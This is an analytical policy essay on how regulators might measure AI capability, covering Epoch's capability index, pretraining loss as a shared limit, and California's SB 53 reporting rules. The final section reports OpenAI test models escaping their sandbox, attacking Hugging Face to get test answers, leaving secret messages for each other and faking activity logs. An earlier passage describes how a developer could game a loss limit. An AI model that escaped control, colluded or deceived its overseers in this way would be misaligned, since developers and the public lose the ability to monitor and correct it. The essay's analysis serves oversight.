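| Mythos Preview is at least as capable as Opus 4.6 in software | METR: overlapping time horizons | Not on this evidence alone |

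The first two results are reliable because the same tester, under the same conditions, found the leading model ahead by a wide margin on more than one test in the same field. A regulator could rely on results like these to impose a duty, as long as it had named the tests in advance and let the developer challenge the set-up.

A regulator should be more careful about using these tests to lift a duty than to impose one. A model that solves a task without cheating has the skill, but a model that fails may have it too, because the tester may have used a poor prompt or set too small a budget, or a filter may have blocked the answer. A developer that wants an exemption because its model is weaker than the reference model should therefore have to give the tester an unfiltered version, enough time and its own best harness.

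## Putting models on one scale with a capability index

CAISI could compare Mythos Preview with Opus 4.8 because it had given both models the same tests. Most pairs of models have only a few tests in common. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* collects 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Testing every model on every benchmark would give 179 × 38 = 6,802 scores, so about four-fifths are missing.

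Old benchmarks also stop separating the best models. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning the leading models all score close to 100 percent. Saturation can happen faster. On the hardest problems in FrontierMath, Opus 4.5 scored below 10 percent in early 2026 and Fable 5 scored 88 percent, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* was reporting 98 percent, as well as 100 percent on ExploitBench, the hacking test on which Kimi K3 had scored 32 percent in July.

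A capability index deals with both problems by combining each model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. The best-known public one is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses the method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

### How the index works

The method relies on models with scores on more than one benchmark. Suppose an older model scored 90 percent on benchmark A and 20 percent on benchmark B. B is evidently harder, so a new model that scores 50 percent on B but hasn't been tested on A would probably score above 90 percent on A. With enough such overlaps, a program can place all the models and benchmarks on the same scale.

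The program assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows this curve:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

P is the expected score, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. When C equals D, the expected score is 50 percent. METR's time horizon and Chatbot Arena's ratings use curves of the same shape. Here the program estimates C, D and α together from the scores alone, with no assumptions about training compute or release dates.

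The slope determines how sharply a benchmark separates models whose capability is close to its difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4.

| Benchmark | Slope | Expected score at ECI 140 | Expected score at ECI 150 | ECI points needed to go from 20 to 80 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
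| WeirdML | 0.08 | 39% | 59% | about 35 |
| ARC-AGI | 0.21 | 25% | 72% | about 13 |

The formula can also estimate capability from a score. A score of 70 percent on WeirdML suggests a capability of 145.4 + ln(0.7 / 0.3) / 0.08 ≈ 156, while the same score on ARC-AGI suggests about 149. If the measured score is wrong by 5 percentage points, the WeirdML estimate moves by about 3 ECI points and the ARC-AGI estimate by about 1. The program computes the capability that best fits all of a model's scores.

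The numbers on the scale are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would not change the predictions, because they depend only on the differences between capability and difficulty. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two models therefore have no margin of error, and every other model's margin applies to its position relative to them.

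Epoch AI leaves missing scores out of the calculation, but it includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10 and 90 percent. Since November 2026 it has used a Bayesian method, which produces a range of plausible values for each model. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, explains that Epoch AI made the change to get better-justified margins of error and to compare models directly. It publishes the average of the plausible values as the model's score, with an interval that has a 90 percent chance of containing the true score.

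No finite capability gives an expected score of exactly 100 percent, so Epoch AI treats perfect scores as 99.9 percent. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, 99.9 percent corresponds to a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and 99.99 percent to 44 points above. The fit also allows for noise, which reduces the effect of this choice, but Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, reports that the choice still matters. It matters most for the strongest models, which get the most perfect scores.

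### Scores in late 2026

Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on the index when Anthropic released it on 9 November, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it about a week later, and Hong describes them as the top two models on the index.

| Model | ECI | Date of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | November 2026 |
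| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | November 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | Autumn 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 161 | August 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 156 | August 2026 |
| GPT-5 | 150 | Fixed |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | Fixed |

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, Fable 5.2's 5-point lead over GPT-6 Astra equals about four months of progress. The latest models are ahead of this trend. Fable 5.2 scores 24 points higher than GPT-5, which came out 15 months earlier, in August 2025, so the gain was about 19 points a year.

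The margins are wide compared with these gaps. Under the older method, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 an interval from 158 to 169, which covers more than nine months of progress at the usual rate. Opus 4.7 was less than 1 point ahead of Opus 4.6, and each had an interval more than 10 points wide.

### How likely is it that one model is ahead?

Suppose a duty applies to every model at least as capable as Atlas 4, the imaginary reference model. Heron 2 has an ECI of 150 and Atlas 4 has 147, each with a standard error of 2. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8 points. Heron 2's 3-point lead is 1.06 standard errors, which gives about an 86 percent chance that it is more capable than Atlas 4.

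The errors in the two scores may be correlated. If both models were tested on the same benchmarks and Epoch AI has overestimated how hard those are, both scores are too high by a similar amount, and the difference between them is more reliable than either score. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the standard error of the difference falls to 2 points and the chance rises to 93 percent.

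A rule therefore has to specify the probability it requires. With independent errors, the choice has these effects:

| Required probability that the model is ahead | Lead it needs over the reference | Equivalent progress at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 points | None |
| 75% | 1.9 points | 1.6 months |
| 90% | 3.6 points | 3.1 months |
| 95% | 4.7 points | 4.0 months |
| 99% | 6.6 points | 5.6 months |

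The probability required before a duty applies should depend on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. If F is the harm from imposing a duty needlessly and M is the harm from missing a model that should have had it, the regulator does best to impose the duty whenever the probability exceeds F / (F + M). If missing a dangerous model is nine times as bad as a needless round of tests, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10 percent. The rule would then cover Heron 2 even if it trailed Atlas 4 by 3.6 points. A needless ban on release does much more harm than needless tests, so a ban should require a higher probability. The 95 percent that scientists often ask for would be a strange choice for most safety duties, because it would exempt a model until it was four months' worth of progress beyond the reference.

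Epoch AI can already supply such probabilities. Bogaart and colleagues report a 72 percent chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99 percent chance that it is more capable than Fable 5.1. A rule that required a 90 percent chance would treat Astra as more capable than Fable 5.1 but not Opus 5.5.

Epoch AI's 99 percent figure is less certain than it looks, because it accounts for noise in the available benchmarks and for missing results but can't account for the possibility that a different, equally reasonable set of benchmarks would reverse the order. In September, *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put Astra 5 points below Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. A regulator that used Epoch AI's figure in court would have to defend the choice of benchmarks separately.

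### Anthropic's internal version

Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, AECI, adapted from Epoch AI's code. *Epoch AI*, an outsider's notes on the organisation and its index, reports that AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models have results on both the public and the internal benchmarks, so AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable.

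The shortage of shared results matters because these results connect the two sets of benchmarks. If the few models tested on both sets happened to do unusually well on Anthropic's internal tests, those tests would look easier than they are. Every model that Anthropic had tested mainly on them would then get too low a score. The order of Anthropic's own models might still be right, but an AECI of 170 would not mean the same as an ECI of 170.

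The growth rates differ too. When METR's staff studied AI research at Anthropic in autumn 2026, they estimated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. With all developers' models included, the figure was 1.4. METR said this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

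dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, puts the trend in METR's graph at 29 points a year, about double the rate for the ECI frontier. Ten points would then take four months on AECI and almost nine on ECI. Part of the difference is that the graph follows one company, including models it has not released, while the ECI frontier includes everyone.

Outsiders can check the direction of the AECI trend but little else. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that the rate at which Anthropic's models improved on the public index also roughly doubled in late 2025, as OpenAI's had in 2024. This makes METR's finding more credible, though nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic was late to get the benefits of large-scale RL. Outsiders can't check the internal results because of Anthropic's redactions to METR's report. AECI may be a good way for Anthropic to compare its own models, but a regulator could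 not use it to compare them with OpenAI's unless it had the internal benchmarks and could run them on both companies' models.

### Dangerous skills that a general score hides

An index can catch models that compute thresholds miss. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the small reasoning model o1-mini scores slightly above GPT-4.5 and about halfway between GPT-4 and GPT-5. But the benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, which suits o1-mini. People who wanted broad factual knowledge might well have ranked GPT-4.5 higher.

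A single score also hides dangerous ability in one field. Suppose a biology model performs at the level of 145 on 40 general benchmarks and at 185 on one biology benchmark. If every benchmark counts equally, its overall score is (40 × 145 + 185) / 41 ≈ 146, so its 40-point advantage in biology raises the score by only about 1 point. Epoch AI itself warns that highly specialised models may get low scores even if they are very capable in their own field.

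For ordinary chatbots the problem is smaller, because models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the single capability number explains about 81 percent of the variation in scores. The exceptions follow a pattern in which Claude models do better than predicted on a software benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models do the reverse. An Epoch AI researcher named this second dimension "Claudiness".

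The natural response is to use a separate index for each field. Epoch AI publishes them for software engineering and mathematics. In the reversal Lee found, GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Fable 5.1 overall (166 to 164) but lower in software engineering (164 to 167). A rule covering models that can write software as well as Fable 5.1 would probably have exempted Astra.

The general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI added 34 for its Cyber ECI, as its *Domain-specific ECI* explains. A law that used a general ECI score to trigger protections against cyberattack would have left out nearly all the direct evidence of hacking ability. The Cyber ECI can also cover a model that has taken too few general tests to get a general score, such as an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

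A Cyber ECI of 165 means that a model hacks about as well as Epoch AI would expect from a model with a general score of 165. The Cyber ECI works for comparing two models, but nobody can use it to tell whether hacking skills are improving faster than other skills, because Epoch AI scales each field's index to grow at the same overall pace as the general index. A legislature that wants to know how soon its threshold will be out of date needs other evidence.

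Epoch AI has no separate index for biology, the field where a regulator might want one most. An index needs many models with results on the same tests, and developers publish few results from tests of dangerous biology. A biology index is still possible in principle. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe a new benchmark from the consultancy SemiAnalysis that covers 11 fields, including biology and cybersecurity, but they chose the fields for their commercial value. For a safety rule, someone would have to choose fields by how dangerous they are and test every model, probably in secret.

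### Who chooses the benchmarks and supplies the scores

In November 2026, three composite measures ranked the two leading models differently. The ECI scored Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra about equally, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put Fable 5.2 first, and SemiAnalysis put GPT-6.2 Astra first. Each organisation chose different tasks, so the rankings could differ without anyone having made a mistake.

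Small decisions about the benchmarks also affect the index. The ECI method uses a model's average score on each benchmark, so splitting a benchmark into two similar halves doubles its weight. Suppose one benchmark puts a model at 160 and three others put it at 150. With equal weights, the average is 152.5. Splitting the first benchmark raises the average to (2 × 160 + 3 × 150) / 5 = 154, although the model has answered the same questions.

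Some of the scores come from developers, who can choose which ones to publish. Epoch AI reduces this bias by adding results from its own tests and from independent leaderboards, which are published whether or not they are favorable. It has more trouble correcting for developers who train their models to do well on particular benchmarks. It sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more. If so, the index understates how far behind those models are.

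Under a legal threshold, a company whose model is just below the limit would gain from publishing no benchmark scores, because a model with fewer than four usable scores has no ECI. Scores near the maximum, such as 98 percent, don't count towards the four, so an honest developer's best model could also end up without an ECI once it scores that high on most of the tests. Unreleased models usually have no public scores either. A regulator would therefore need the power to have a tester run a set list of benchmarks before release.

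The calculation is easier to check, because Epoch AI's *Overview* links to public code and anyone with the same scores can repeat the fit. Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the method, and two of its researchers are among the five authors, but Epoch AI has full rights over the index. DeepMind's involvement is a reason for a regulator to run the code itself, which would take a competent statistician very little time. The regulator should also keep its own copy of the code and data, because Epoch AI can change the method at any time and did so in November.

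### A fixed score or a rank

A model's score can change even when the model stays the same. Epoch AI recalculates all its scores together as new results come in. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 when Lee wrote about it and 169 by November. The new Bayesian method changed scores by only about 1 point on average, so most of the increase probably came from new test results. A rule with a threshold of 168 would not have applied to Astra at first but would have by November. On Artificial Analysis' index, the same model fell from 61 in September to about 57 in November, presumably because the company had changed the tests.

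A law with a fixed score also covers more models every year. Fable 5 would have passed a threshold of 160 by one point in August 2026. If the frontier keeps rising by 14 points a year from Fable 5.2's 174, the best model in November 2029 will score 216, and many cheap and ordinary models will be above 160. That is the right outcome if 160 is where models become able to do something dangerous, because they keep that ability when better models appear, though the danger may shrink if defences improve.

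A relative rule can stop covering a model even though the model hasn't changed. Suppose a law covered every model within 10 points of the record. On 8 November 2026 the record was 169, so the law would have covered models scoring at least 159, including Fable 5 at 161. The next day Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which would have raised the threshold to 164 and excluded Fable 5. Five months earlier, the US government had thought Fable 5 dangerous enough for export controls. A relative rule suits duties meant for whoever is in the lead, such as looking for new kinds of risk.

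"Within 10 points" also assumes that a point means the same everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI designed the scale to be linear, so that a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the size of a point depends on modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ. The objection is sound, but it affects the distances between models much more than their order. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, which gives the distances some meaning outside the index, although that relationship could change.

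A rule that covered the top five models would not require knowing how far apart the models are on the scale. But a company could push its rivals off the list by releasing several strong versions of one model.

The most durable wording would name a reference model and a probability, for example "at least a 25 percent chance of being more capable than Fable 5 in hacking". This comparison would still hold if Epoch AI rescaled the index, because both models' scores would change together, whereas a fixed threshold like 160 would have to be updated. The regulator would still have to run Fable 5 on new benchmarks as the old ones saturate, so it would need access to the model for as long as the rule was in force. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from everyone within days of its release. Using an open-weight reference model would avoid the risk of losing access.

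## Pretraining loss as a shared measure between developers

Epoch AI has to keep adding benchmarks to its index because the best models keep reaching full marks on the old ones. Pretraining loss avoids this problem because it has no full marks to reach. Developers track it in every large training run but rarely publish it for frontier models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed that developers use the measure to agree on when to stop. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) with Anthropic's own curve and three objections.

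### What Pachocki proposed

Pachocki argues that most AI methods only use the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict, or equivalently to compress, a huge amount of text. In his view, surprising new abilities appear mainly when prediction improves, so measuring how well a model predicts text should show when to expect more of them.

He proposes "common limits", based on perplexity (another way of expressing loss) and other measurements. No developer would cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Developers would then agree on the next limit. His example of a milestone is a successor to tools that check a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

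Pachocki did not choose the number, the other measurements or who would judge the milestone. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reports that OpenAI staff said they were not making a specific proposal yet. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that the discussion could help companies write the safety standards they had promised in the White House accord. That would give the accord a measure of capability, which it lacks.

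### Loss and perplexity

For a text of N tokens, the loss is

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

where each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e^L, so loss is the logarithm of perplexity. If a model gives the right tokens of a four-token text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4, their product is 0.04. The loss is −ln(0.04) / 4 ≈ 0.80 and the perplexity is about 2.2. The model is then about as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens.

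overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the values that Pachocki singled out. The perplexities and probabilities below follow from the formula, and the probabilities are geometric means.

| Loss | Perplexity | Probability given to the right token | What Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | First groundbreaking results in mathematics |
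| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50 to 51% | Further "transformative capabilities" |

A fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would be 0.08, the same as from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Pachocki admits he doesn't know what the new capabilities would be. Nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss either, as the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky noted in a comment quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A limit of 0.70 would therefore be a guess about where danger starts, much like a limit of 10^26 FLOP.

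### Why the two companies' figures can't be compared

The loss in these figures is an average per token, and developers cut text into tokens of different lengths. Suppose Atlas 4, the imaginary reference model, has a loss of 0.80 with tokens that average 4 bytes (about four characters of English), and Heron 2 has a loss of 0.60 with tokens that average 3 bytes. On a 1,200-byte file, Atlas 4 predicts 300 tokens, for a total loss of 300 × 0.80 = 240. Heron 2 predicts 400 tokens, for a total loss of 400 × 0.60 = 240. The two models predict the file equally well, but a rule that stops models with a loss below 0.70 per token would stop Heron 2 and not Atlas 4.

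Dividing the loss per token by the bytes per token removes the difference, since 0.80 / 4 and 0.60 / 3 both equal 0.20 per byte. According to Davidmanheim, Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so without this correction Anthropic's models would look closer to the limit than they are. OpenAI staff replied that the correction is easy to make, which is true.

The choice of text is a harder problem. OpenAI measures loss on part of its own code that it keeps out of training, and Anthropic uses its own code. Code is more predictable than most prose, and some code is more predictable than the rest. A developer's models may also have learned the company's coding habits from the rest of its code.

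Kaplan says outsiders can compare only the slopes of the two curves, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Even that takes care, because if the loss per byte fell from 0.20 to 0.18 for both imaginary models, the loss per token would fall by 0.08 for Atlas and 0.06 for Heron. The percentage fall would be the same, but only if both developers used the same text.

To rank models from different developers, an outside tester would have to test them all on the same text, which would have to be secret and newer than their training data so that none of them had trained on it. The tester would also need access to each model as it was before reinforcement learning, including the probabilities it gives to each token. Developers of closed models seldom offer this access. When the text leaked or became old, the tester could replace it and measure the reference model again on the new text.

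OpenAI's own figures may not be comparable with each other either. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published curve doesn't correct for this. If the new tokens were 5 percent longer, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would equal 0.91 × 1.05 ≈ 0.96 in the new units. GPT-4o, at about 0.904, would then be a clear improvement on GPT-4 instead of roughly its equal.

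### What a limit would have stopped

Kaplan's main objection is that loss does not measure what models learn in reinforcement learning. He compared the published losses of OpenAI's models with their scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. The last column of this table applies a hypothetical limit that forbids any loss below 0.90.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | Under a limit of 0.90 |
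|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | Allowed |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | Allowed |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | Allowed |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | Stopped |

This limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 but not o3, which scores 12 points higher. A stricter limit would not have helped much. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, so any limit that stopped o1 would also have stopped GPT-4o, an ordinary chatbot that scores 15.5 points lower. A limit of 0.903 would have separated o3 from GPT-4o in principle, but the difference between their losses is too small for a legal duty to depend on.

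Anthropic's own models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, but their AECI scores were 130, 133 and 140. Outsiders can't check AECI, but o1-mini, a reasoning model, also scores slightly above GPT-4.5 on the public index.

Pachocki acknowledges in his post that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity, and he wants limits to include other measurements. Kaplan's figures are strong evidence against a limit based on loss alone, but they don't show that loss is useless when combined with other measurements. For example, a rule against any model with a loss below 0.90 or an AECI above 140 would have stopped o1, o3 and GPT-4.5 but allowed GPT-4o.

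### The acceleration of 2026

Two days after OpenAI published its figures, METR analysed them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). METR fitted two straight lines to the loss curve, leaving out an unreleased OpenAI model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

The rate determines how soon a developer would reach any given limit. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one.

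Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes several cautions that METR has since added. The acceleration is between fourfold and tenfold, depending on how one fits the trend. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling in earlier years while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

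The flat years are easy to see in OpenAI's data. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers the explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. METR's line bends at almost exactly that time.

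If gw is right, the longer average is a better guide to the future than the slope since February. Loss fell from 0.91 at GPT-4's release in March 2023 to 0.76 by November 2026 at the latest, or about 0.04 a year. At that rate, reaching 0.70 would take another year and a half. The weaker bend in Anthropic's curve fits this explanation, since a general speed-up in AI research should have affected both companies. But the decline in Anthropic's loss also seems to have sped up somewhat, so catching up may not explain the whole speed-up.

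The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the bend in OpenAI's curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. OpenAI concedes that it tested on only a small amount of held-out text. Mowshowitz doubts that the small sample explains the bend, but only OpenAI can repeat the measurement on more text.

METR finds no matching acceleration in the ECI or in its own capability index. In a research note of 5 December, three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as a long chain of thought. Improvements in this can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly changes. OpenAI's gains may have come mostly from such improvements before 2026 and more from pretraining since, in which case total capability could have risen steadily. METR calls this a possible explanation, and the note has had less review than its reports. If it is correct, a regulator tracking only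 loss would have seen progress stall and then speed up sharply, while one tracking only the capability index would have missed this change.

### How much progress a limit would leave

Vladimir Ivanov, then at the research group Aether, tried to estimate how much models improve when loss stays the same. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, used 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters. He measured the loss of the pretrained model behind each one on web pages, code and other text, all newer than the models' training data, and corrected for the length of tokens. He then fitted a formula of this form:

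ECI = a + b × loss + c × release date

The constant c, the yearly gain for models with the same loss, was 6.9 ECI points, with a 95 percent interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so the gain at fixed loss was about 52 percent of the total, with an interval from 35 to 75 percent. If loss had stayed fixed for two years, the best score would have risen by about 14 points, compared with about 27 without a limit on loss.

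Ivanov concludes that a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result carries over to closed models. He isn't sure it does. The models in his sample came from developers who were free to improve pretraining. Under a limit, those developers would put more of their money and staff into post-training, which could make progress at fixed loss faster than he measured. But post-training might run out of easy gains without better pretrained models, which would slow progress.

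The study is also useful because it measured models from several developers on the same texts in the same units, which OpenAI and Anthropic have not done. The three kinds of text gave similar results, which partly answers Ord's further objection that OpenAI's code-based test favours recent models, which developers train more heavily on code. Ivanov's formula, which uses only loss and release date, accounted for 90 percent of the variation in ECI scores, so loss evidently carries a good deal of information about capability when the release date is also known.

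### Making the number worse on purpose

A limit on loss gives a developer a reason to make its model look worse at prediction. Kaplan objects that how a developer arranges training or formats the test can change the measured loss.

Suppose the limit is 0.70 and Heron has a model with a loss of 0.68. Heron adds a step that mixes the model's predictions with 10 percent random guessing. A token that had probability p now has at least 0.9 × p, so the loss rises by at most −ln(0.9) ≈ 0.105. The measured loss could be as high as 0.785, well above the limit. The model's most likely token stays the same, and Heron can remove the extra step after the test. Ivanov gives a more extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, though it could be as capable as any other model.

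In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that developers could easily raise perplexity with trivial loss of the skills they care about. Davidmanheim thinks most other plausible measures are easier to game, but agrees that a developer could sabotage its result on a particular text. An inspector with the weights and the testing software could spot Heron's trick, but a regulator who received only the number could not. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that Kaplan's post also suggests regulatory scrutiny might deter gaming.

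### Pushing work into reinforcement learning

Even an honest developer would respond to a limit on loss by doing more reinforcement learning (RL). Kaplan warns that this "may be a more dangerous path", but the evidence doesn't settle whether it is. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which Pachocki wrote with OpenAI colleagues, found that both pretraining and RL can make monitoring harder. Models with lower perplexity can work out more without writing their reasoning down, and RL can increase a model's control over what it writes.

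Lorica (2026), drawing on Kaplan's reply, notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that a limit would also leave developers time to find better training methods. Stein-Perlman objects to any limit on finished models for a related reason. Research continues while the limit is in force, so capabilities could jump when it ends or when someone steals the methods. He would rather limit compute or delay the use of new models. A limit on compute would slow experiments as well as the final training run, but someone would have to count all of that compute.

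### The case for loss

Loss still has advantages over the other measures. OpenAI has tracked it since at least 2019 and has measured it on its internal code since GPT-3.5, which is longer than most benchmarks last. Lorica notes that improvements in loss have accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity while many benchmarks became obsolete. Loss can't fall below its irreducible part, but it approaches that limit gradually.

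Loss also reflects efficiency gains that a compute count misses. Suppose Heron trains two models with 10^25 FLOP each, and better data lowers the second model's loss from 0.85 to 0.78. A compute threshold would apply equally to both, while a loss limit of 0.80 would stop only the second. A METR researcher who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, considers perplexity much better than compute because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from efficiency. A loss limit would also avoid most of the arguments about whether to count practice text, merged models or failed runs, because it depends on the result of pretraining rather than the work that went into it.

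Another advantage of loss is that a developer can measure it during pretraining and forecast it from smaller runs before the main run starts. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and says it can predict how strong a model will be after pretraining. Loss could therefore trigger duties that apply during training, such as protection against theft. A test of the finished model would be a much better basis for decisions about release.

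### Kaplan's other measures

Kaplan wants to track the overall capability of models, along with their ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He offers to share data with OpenAI and others. He wants to avoid a process in which AI systems improve their successors without human oversight, and the speed of research is more directly relevant to that than pretraining loss is. He concedes that the evidence is preliminary and circumstantial, and that there is no solid science of alignment yet.

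His post also discusses evaluators inside the companies and independent testers outside them. The Rupture Brief notes that Pachocki's post, and a later essay by Altman and Brockman, mention no outside checks. This is the more important difference between the two companies' positions. Each can still calculate its own loss on its own code, but an agreement between rivals is fragile if neither can check the other's figures.

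Research speed would be the hardest of Kaplan's measures to put into a rule. When METR studied it at Anthropic in October 2026, much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. A loss test would be simpler for an outsider to run because it would need only one hidden text and one calculation. It would also require less secrecy, since the tester could tell the public whether a model was past the limit without revealing its exact loss, which Pachocki worried would help OpenAI's competitors.

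## California's 10^26 line and the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and datasets. OpenAI wanted to measure how well the models could hack, so it had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and kept the models in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models got out and attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test, apparently without being told to. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) identifies one of them as GPT-5.6 Sol and another as a more powerful, unreleased OpenAI model.

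California's SB 53 had been in force for half a year. It requires frontier developers to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. But on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at that office, told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

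The public therefore knows only what the two companies chose to disclose and what OpenAI let outsiders investigate. The research groups METR and Redwood Research could examine 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities as early as May. Both groups also agreed not to look into how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

### Why the law did not require a report

An incident has to meet two conditions. It must pertain "to one or more of its frontier models", in the words of the law as Counsel Stack reproduces them, so at least one model involved must have taken more than 10^26 operations to train. It must also belong to one of four categories, which a 2025 California Assembly analysis of the bill sets out and Arnold and Llerena apply to the hack:

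| Reportable incident | Does the hack qualify? |
|---|---|
| Someone gets at a model's weights without permission, and a person dies or is injured | No |
| A catastrophic risk causes harm, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No |
| A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured | No, because nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Disputed |

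California's law excludes only tests designed to elicit the deception itself. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking inside a closed environment, and Arnold and Llerena think the hack arguably falls outside the exclusion. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* goes too far in reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

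They were less sure about deception, because in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, METR and Redwood reported that the models had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. Deception is now much easier to argue than it was when Snow spoke. The hardest requirement to meet is still "materially increased catastrophic risk", since the hack injured nobody and did limited financial damage. The state's conclusion is defensible, but a court could disagree.

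The compute condition may have been a second obstacle. American developers no longer publish their training compute, so outsiders can't tell whether either of the two models had passed 10^26. If no model involved had passed it, OpenAI would have had nothing to report under SB 53 even if the attack had killed someone. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing it was "no secret" that no frontier company met the law's "thresholds" when the law passed. Mission Local takes her to mean the thresholds for reporting an incident. But those apply to incidents rather than companies, so she may have meant the compute threshold.

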